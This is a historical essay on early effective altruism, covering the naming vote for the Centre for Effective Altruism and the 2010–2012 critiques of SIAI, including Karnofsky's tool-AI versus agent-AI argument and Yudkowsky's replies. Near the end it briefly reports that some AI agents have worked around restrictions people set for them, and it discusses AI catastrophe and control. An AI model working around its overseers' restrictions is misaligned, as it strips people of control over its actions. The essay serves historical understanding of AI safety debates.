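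Giving What We Can worked only on poverty, but 80,000 Hours was open to any cause. MacAskill reported that in a survey of 26 of its members that May, 34% (about nine people) planned to give to work on existential risk and 61% (about sixteen) to reducing global poverty. He called the survey preliminary and didn't explain how he had chosen the 26. Even if they were a random sample, the true share for existential risk could have been anywhere from about a fifth to just over half. The respondents were describing donations they hoped to make over their lifetimes, averaging $1 million each.

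A reader who cared most about existential risk asked why he should pay to raise money that would mostly go to other causes. If a third of the money raised goes to existential risk, 80,000 Hours must raise more than three dollars for every dollar it receives for such a donor to do better than by giving to existential risk directly. MacAskill expected it to pass that test and said it had done so up to then. He added that people who start thinking about effective altruism quite often come to believe that existential risk is one of the most important causes, or the most important.

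MacAskill gave his own views in an exchange about meat. A commenter worried that saving people's lives might do more harm than good, because they will go on to eat factory-farmed animals. MacAskill estimated that a year of an average American's life requires 3.6 years of factory-farmed chickens' lives. If a chicken's year is ten times as bad as the American's year is good, the harm is 36 times the benefit. But he thought most of the benefit of saving a life came from very slightly speeding up technological progress, which would help people for as long as humanity lasted, and he expected factory farming to disappear within a few centuries. He added in brackets that, for anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing that risk is far more valuable than fighting poverty. At the time, members of the society he had co-founded could pledge money only to fight poverty.

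### 567 possible names

By August 2011 the two Oxford groups wanted to hire staff, so they planned to register as a single charity, which needed a name. They also lacked a good word for the people they were trying to recruit. The usual one was the tongue-in-cheek "super-hardcore do-gooder". "'Do-gooder' is the current term, and it sucks," MacAskill wrote to colleagues that October. For *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, MacAskill (2014) went back through the old emails to find out how the groups had chosen the charity's name.

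The directors decided in November to settle both questions by a vote. An organiser called Tom, writing from a ski resort that had no snow, sorted the suggestions into three lists and asked everyone to combine them:

| Part of the name | Options |
|---|---|
| Who they were | altruist, do-gooder, utilitarian, humanist, empathetic, philanthropist, consequentialist, positive, benetarian |
| How they did it | hardcore, dedicated, rational, professional, optimal, high impact, evidence-based, effective, biggest |
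| What the body was | alliance, group, centre, community, institute, network, association |

Taking one word from each list gives 9 × 9 × 7 = 567 possible names, including the Hardcore Do-Gooder Alliance. This process produced fifteen names, nine of them containing "altruism" or "altruist". The fifteen included the Rational Altruist Community, the Effective Utilitarian Community, the High Impact Alliance and the Big Visions Network. Three used "optimal", the adjective used on LessWrong, including the Optimal Altruism Network. The voters also had fun with acronyms, and one remembered the Federation for Effective Altruism Research, or FEAR.

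Seventeen people voted, including Ord, MacAskill and Todd. MacAskill wanted "effective altruism", while Michelle Hutchinson, one of the first planned employees, preferred "rational altruism". People connected with Leverage Research, an American group, liked "strategic altruism". Nobody felt very strongly about the choice. The name "Centre for Effective Altruism" won by a clear margin. According to a comment apparently by MacAskill, another of his suggestions, the Institute for the Development of Effective Altruism (IDEA), came second, though it isn't among the fifteen names he published.

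MacAskill dates the vote to 5 December 2011 in his 2014 history, but to 3 December in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). In his email, Tom asked for ideas by 9 p.m. on a Sunday, with the vote to follow. If he meant Sunday 4 December, the vote must have been on the 5th, but he could have meant an earlier Sunday.

The voters chose a name without defining it. MacAskill later led the work on a definition for the Centre. That definition described effective altruism as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the result. It doesn't oblige anyone to give a particular amount, or to give at all, unlike the pledge and Singer's argument that people have a duty to give.

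### How the name got out

The Centre for Effective Altruism was supposed to be a legal entity that the public never saw. MacAskill thought effective altruism was too abstract an idea to catch on. Mark Lee, one of the voters, and Geoff Anders of Leverage disagreed, and he later conceded that they were right.

The name took more than a year to become established. 80,000 Hours published a page about effective altruism on 5 March 2012. A week later Jeff Kaufman, an American blogger who wrote about giving, was still asking readers what to call the movement. In *A Name for a Movement?* (Kaufman, 2012), he listed eight names already in use, including Optimal Philanthropy, Efficient Charity and Effective Altruism, and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". GiveWell used "rational altruism" for a while. Even MacAskill opened his November 2012 appeal to LessWrong by talking about "optimal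 philanthropy". In February 2013 Kaufman added a note to his post saying that the community seemed to have standardised on "Effective Altruism".

The High Impact Network (THINK), whose name was also left over from the Oxford brainstorming, did much of the early promotion. Its founders wanted a chapter at as many universities as possible, with ready-made lessons that any bright student could teach. WeAreNow (2012) announced the project on the utilitarian forum Felicifia in *Strategic/Effective Altruism Network*. A forum member passed on a criticism he had heard, that LessWrong's members outnumbered every other group and so might dominate the network and put off newcomers who didn't think existential risk was the best cause. WeAreNow replied that this hadn't happened and that many of those involved were new to the movement.

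THINK launched on LessWrong that August. Arnold (2012), in *The High Impact Network (THINK)*, told "Less Wrong veterans" that they would recognise the basics of optimal philanthropy, and said the organisers had settled on "effective altruism" after much deliberation. A commenter advised removing existential risk and transhumanism (using technology to go beyond human limits) from the website. The reply was that THINK had a limited "weird-budget" and might drop the word "transhumanism", but that dropping existential risk would defeat much of the purpose.

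Arnold reported that twenty meetups were about to start. A sceptic saw little sign of them on the website and pointed out that joining a Facebook group takes no commitment. The sceptic was right to be cautious, since THINK, according to EA Forum, had about 25 volunteers and a presence on about a dozen American campuses in its first two years, and then declined. By then the name had reached a much bigger audience through Singer's TED talk about effective altruism, which he gave in March 2013 and which went online that May. MacAskill thinks the talk is what established the term.

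### Who said it first?

People had used the phrase before the vote. In January 2003 someone called Anand created a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology that Yudkowsky had started. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias that anyone who wants "to be an effective altruist" must think with the part of the brain that handles the zeroes in a number, instead of the part that gets upset about one oil-soaked bird. Kaufman came across the sentence in 2014.

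One reader of MacAskill's history thought it was unfair to SIAI, since Ord and many others at the Centre read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's old posts were available. Yudkowsky himself was proud of having used the phrase once, but thought that saying he had coined it might give him too much credit, since the Oxford group had arrived at it again by a more careful process. He also said he would have been more surprised if Ord had remembered the sentence than if he hadn't. The emails support Yudkowsky's view. The winning name came from a list of ordinary adjectives and nouns, and MacAskill recorded no one proposing it because they had read it somewhere, though a voter could still have half-remembered it.

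It is harder to say who started the movement. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes four overlapping communities: SIAI and LessWrong, GiveWell, Felicifia and the Oxford groups. This fits the evidence better than histories that begin in Oxford, because several people were active in more than one community. At least four of the seventeen voters, including Ord and MacAskill, had been active on Felicifia, and so had Shulman. In October 2012, 80,000 Hours wrote in *Introducing THINK* (2012) that "not long ago, there were zero organizations focused on effective altruism." People from GiveWell and LessWrong had good reason to object to such histories, since GiveWell had been looking for the most effective charities since 2007 and LessWrong had held its essay contest a year before the vote. The Oxford groups did add things that LessWrong's discussions lacked, including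 a public pledge, a careers service and, from the summer of 2012, full-time staff at Giving What We Can.

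## What did Karnofsky and earlier critics hold against SIAI, and how did it answer?

Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, gave money to SIAI although he could not tell whether its claims were true. In August 2010 he asked the forum how someone with his limited schooling could check them. Before giving SIAI most of his donations, he would have to believe that superhuman AI was possible, that it would improve itself quickly rather than over centuries, and that Yudkowsky was the right person to deal with it. He also wondered why so few other people were warning of the danger.

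Yudkowsky replied that donors should still give everything to the charity with the highest expected value, despite their doubts. He first thought Kruel was looking for an excuse not to help, and apologised when he learned that Kruel was a donor. The most useful answer addressed experts' silence. According to one commenter, the philosopher David Chalmers thought human-level AI by 2100 was more likely than not, but had said nothing in public until SIAI invited him to speak at its summit, partly because the topic carried a stigma. This was a reason not to read much into the silence of experts, though it gave Kruel no better way to check SIAI's claims.

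### Sinick's advice to wait

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), Sinick, who would share the essay prize that December, concluded that donations to SIAI probably increased the risk of extinction. He wrote that he had met many clever people as a graduate student in mathematics, and that most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. Sinick believed this had made them less willing to think about existential risk. He quoted Yudkowsky's plan that, if a meteorite hit him, one colleague would take responsibility for the planet's safety and another would watch for a second Eliezer Yudkowsky. Sinick's only evidence was the reactions of people he knew, and Shulman thought SIAI had done more good than harm to the reputation of existential risk as a topic.

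A few days later Sinick complained that SIAI was not transparent and recommended VillageReach instead. A commenter pointed out that this made no sense for donors who cared most about extinction, and said that if SIAI was harmful, they should fund another project against extinction or save for one. Sinick agreed and instead advised donors to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations for later grants, until a more transparent organisation appeared. He also promised SIAI $2,000 if GiveWell gave it two stars within a year.

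Yudkowsky wrote that he had "difficulty taking this seriously" and left the answer to others. One monthly donor said this response had done more than anything else to persuade them to stop giving. Yudkowsky then wrote that the argument made him tired, that people were holding him to an impossible standard, and that if they wanted better public relations, they could give SIAI the money to hire someone. Another reader found this second reply more reassuring than anything else in the dispute.

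In February 2014 Sinick added a note to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* saying that he had based it on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of SIAI. He still thought his concerns had been legitimate, but he now thought they mattered less than he had believed and no longer applied to the institute.

### Hold or sell?

Karnofsky had already decided against SIAI by June 2010, when he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that SIAI was not a strong opportunity for donors. That August he explained in the comments that the arguments for existential risk charities sounded equally good to him whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff. He thought a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would be worth a lot of investment, but he couldn't say that SIAI's chance of success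 was above any particular number.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran SIAI's programme for visiting fellows. SIAI was spending about $500,000 a year and had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. When Karnofsky asked if more money would allow it to do more, Murray said it had no immediate plans for more funding. Five months later SIAI began its second matching drive. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had corrected the interview notes before publication, but one defender later complained that none of SIAI's leaders had seen them. The defender also said Murray knew nothing about SIAI's plans or finances.

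Karnofsky wanted to know whether to tell SIAI's existing donors to keep giving ("hold") or to stop ("sell"). He saw few impressive achievements by SIAI, such as patents or commercial products, and suggested that a team with rare insight into AI should be able to make money in a harmless field such as speech recognition or translation. SIAI feared that publishing anything generally useful for building AI would bring dangerous AI closer. Translation proved a poor example of a harmless field, because in 2017 Google researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to translate text.

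Murray mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of SIAI's ideas and found none. Karnofsky and Tallinn talked by phone that May and continued by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more and compared SIAI's task to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky answered that people who know nothing about bombs can't help the bomb squad. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, said there might be no bomb, or that trying to defuse it might set it off. Tallinn wanted SIAI to do more research, but he agreed that it seemed to have enough money for its current work.

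### A bet that nobody could test

Karnofsky set out his full case on LessWrong in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. Kruel, Sinick, Amodei and Muehlhauser had read drafts, and Muehlhauser said the complaints were generally either correct or ones SIAI had never clearly answered. Karnofsky thought SIAI's work would most likely make no difference, and that if it did make one, it would increase the risk of extinction.

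He asked readers to imagine that SIAI had built a powerful AI with a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and had a formal argument that an AI maximising this score would do what humans want. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked the argument, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The formula might not capture its designers' values, or those values might have terrible consequences. The AI might also have a false picture of the world, which nobody would notice until it had changed a great deal. He quoted LessWrong member Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still make mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. SIAI would be risking the world on a complicated theory without any experiment to test it.

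Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He claimed only that an AI built without one was certain to go wrong. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added several more ways it could fail. But he thought not trying was worse, so the objection counted against SIAI only if someone had a safer plan. Karnofsky replied that there might be safer approaches nobody had thought of yet. That may be true, but such approaches would help only if somebody found them in time.

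### Google Maps as a model for AI

Karnofsky did have one safer plan to suggest. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it or ask for another. It doesn't try to get the car anywhere, so it has no reason to trick the driver. He thought powerful AI could work the same way, and described the difference between a tool and an agent as two versions of a two-step program:

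| | Tool AI | Agent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action scores highest, using existing data | Calculate which action scores highest, using existing data |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user | Execute the action |

Karnofsky argued that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that people could use a powerful tool AI to work out how to build a safe agent, which would make SIAI's earlier theory unnecessary. He complained that SIAI simply assumed a powerful AI would be an agent. Some people had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power before their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to apply SIAI's theory, so it would be better to work on security.

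Yudkowsky replied that summarising is much harder than it sounds. A chess computer chooses its move by searching through billions of possible sequences. If an AI claims that a certain stretch of DNA produces a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check. Somebody must therefore program the AI to choose among possible explanations, and every rule for choosing can go wrong. If the AI picks whatever leaves the user with accurate beliefs, it might tell a patient that death is certain and close, and the patient might then give up and die, making the prediction accurate. If it picks whatever leads to a good result, it may say false things. The designers of a tool would need much the same expertise as the designers of an agent, and SIAI existed to develop that expertise.

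He also denied that software naturally gives advice and waits for a person to decide. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs buy shares without first getting approval. He thought it unfair to call SIAI negligent for leaving out tool AI, since pioneers of the field such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen it as the obvious solution either.

In the comments, Karnofsky said that programmers routinely make complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky countered with the program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, so it would be hard to say why it made any particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of finding out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

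AI in 2026 doesn't fit either man's picture well. Developers train neural networks on huge amounts of text and on tasks, without writing down a utility function. Early chatbots only answered questions, much like Karnofsky's tools. But the steps inside a neural network are even harder to summarise than a chess computer's search, and companies now widely run the same models as agents. They do this roughly as Tallinn had warned in his emails, where he said anybody could connect a question-answering AI to a "trivial" program that asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Karnofsky counted on the separation between working out an answer and acting on it for safety, but that separation also made it easy to turn a tool into an agent. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, though he had told Tallinn that connecting Google Maps to a car would not tempt any reasonable person.

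Some of these agents have also worked around restrictions that people set for them. Karnofsky was right that useful AI could run as a tool, but wrong to expect that people would mostly leave it that way. Muehlhauser had predicted in his reply strong economic incentives to turn tools into agents.

### Too specific a future

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that SIAI's work would matter only if a single system overtook people in everything at once, before specialised programs had changed the world or made the problem much easier to study. He told Tallinn that SIAI's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. He also thought friendliness might simply come with success, because programmers tend to judge a program's intelligence by whether it gives helpful answers. He thought it over 90% likely that SIAI's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn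 out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

If both of Karnofsky's 90% figures are right, there is less than a 1% chance that SIAI's theory proves relevant and that an AI built on it turns out well. But he had also said that cutting the odds of catastrophe by 1% would be worth a lot. His case against donating therefore depended heavily on his claims that SIAI's approach was more dangerous than the alternatives and that its staff were not up to the job.

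Muehlhauser answered that the case for SIAI did not depend on an intelligence explosion. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people like. Research could improve the odds that they would, and since it might take decades, it should start early. He added that SIAI wanted experts who could study whatever kind of AI seemed likely, rather than commit to one design.

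This made SIAI's mission more plausible but harder to judge. Karnofsky pointed out that donors can check whether an organisation has completed a narrow task, but have to trust the staff of one that promises to do whatever reduces the risk from AI. Muehlhauser's broad argument has held up better than SIAI's original plan. Companies now employ people to stop AI systems from pursuing unwanted goals, but those people don't do this by writing a utility function and proving that it is safe.

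### Advice from *Nonprofits for Dummies*

Karnofsky did not think SIAI's staff had earned that trust. He had seen no statement from its best-known supporters, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, endorsing its specific views, and he suspected that both men disagreed with those views. SIAI also lacked regular tests that would show whether it was succeeding. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but he saw no evidence of this in what they had achieved. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, but he compared them to a good series of essays on basketball, which would not show that the author could play.

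He was also bothered by the theft of $118,803 from SIAI in 2009, 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. He had found no satisfactory public explanation of it.

Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He agreed that SIAI lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get any. He thought SIAI's people were more rational than most but had often overestimated themselves, and that its leaders had been "pretty irrational" about building an organisation. But he disputed Karnofsky's use of success as a test of rationality, arguing that rationality predicts success only weakly, and less reliably than inheriting a billion dollars does. Karnofsky maintained that rationality strongly predicts success among people as privileged as SIAI's supporters.

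Muehlhauser reported that two former employees had stolen the money. In 2012 SIAI won judgments ordering them to repay all of it, and it had recovered several thousand dollars. It had since merged its bank accounts, and at least three staff members and the treasurer checked them regularly. Yudkowsky explained in the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that the board had expected donors to punish SIAI for reporting the theft. The board reported it anyway, partly because it felt it owed donors honesty and partly because embezzlers often move from charity to charity when nobody prosecutes them. SIAI still had no outside audit, but Muehlhauser said it was hiring a bookkeeper to get the accounts into a state an auditor could approve.

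He was harsher in the comments on Karnofsky's post. When he became director and phoned SIAI's advisers, most said nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. He wrote that the donor database, strategic plan and proper bookkeeping he had introduced were all "literally from the *Nonprofits for Dummies* book". He blamed a lack of rationality rather than a lack of money. Yudkowsky said he had never had the ability to run the organisation and had known it, and that donors' money had kept SIAI going long enough to find someone who could run it.

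Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and SIAI used 13,940. Some donors liked what they read, including one commenter who gave $3,000 and another who gave $1,100. Karnofsky was not persuaded. Muehlhauser had offered the Sequences, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and the Singularity Summit as evidence of what SIAI could do, and Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough evidence.

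### A promising cause without a charity

Although Karnofsky criticised SIAI, he called reducing existential risk a relatively promising area for philanthropy and put it on the agenda of GiveWell Labs, a new project that could consider any kind of giving. But he didn't think donors should support an organisation just because nobody else was doing the work. He recommended a donor-advised fund, as Sinick had in 2010, and thought losing donations might push SIAI to improve. Muehlhauser worried that the charities running such funds could ignore donors' wishes, but after looking into it he agreed that the large ones were unlikely to. He still thought reforming SIAI would be easier than starting again, because it already had donors, supporters and experience.

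In a January 2014 conversation (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), Karnofsky said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a broader category than existential risks. In September 2016, when he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell Labs, he published an account of how he had come to see the risks of AI as far more important than he once had. In the 2011 interview, he had doubted SIAI partly because the people who ought to know better mostly ignored its arguments. By 2016 he had concluded that no established field had the expertise to judge the danger, and he was surprised that something so important had received so little attention.
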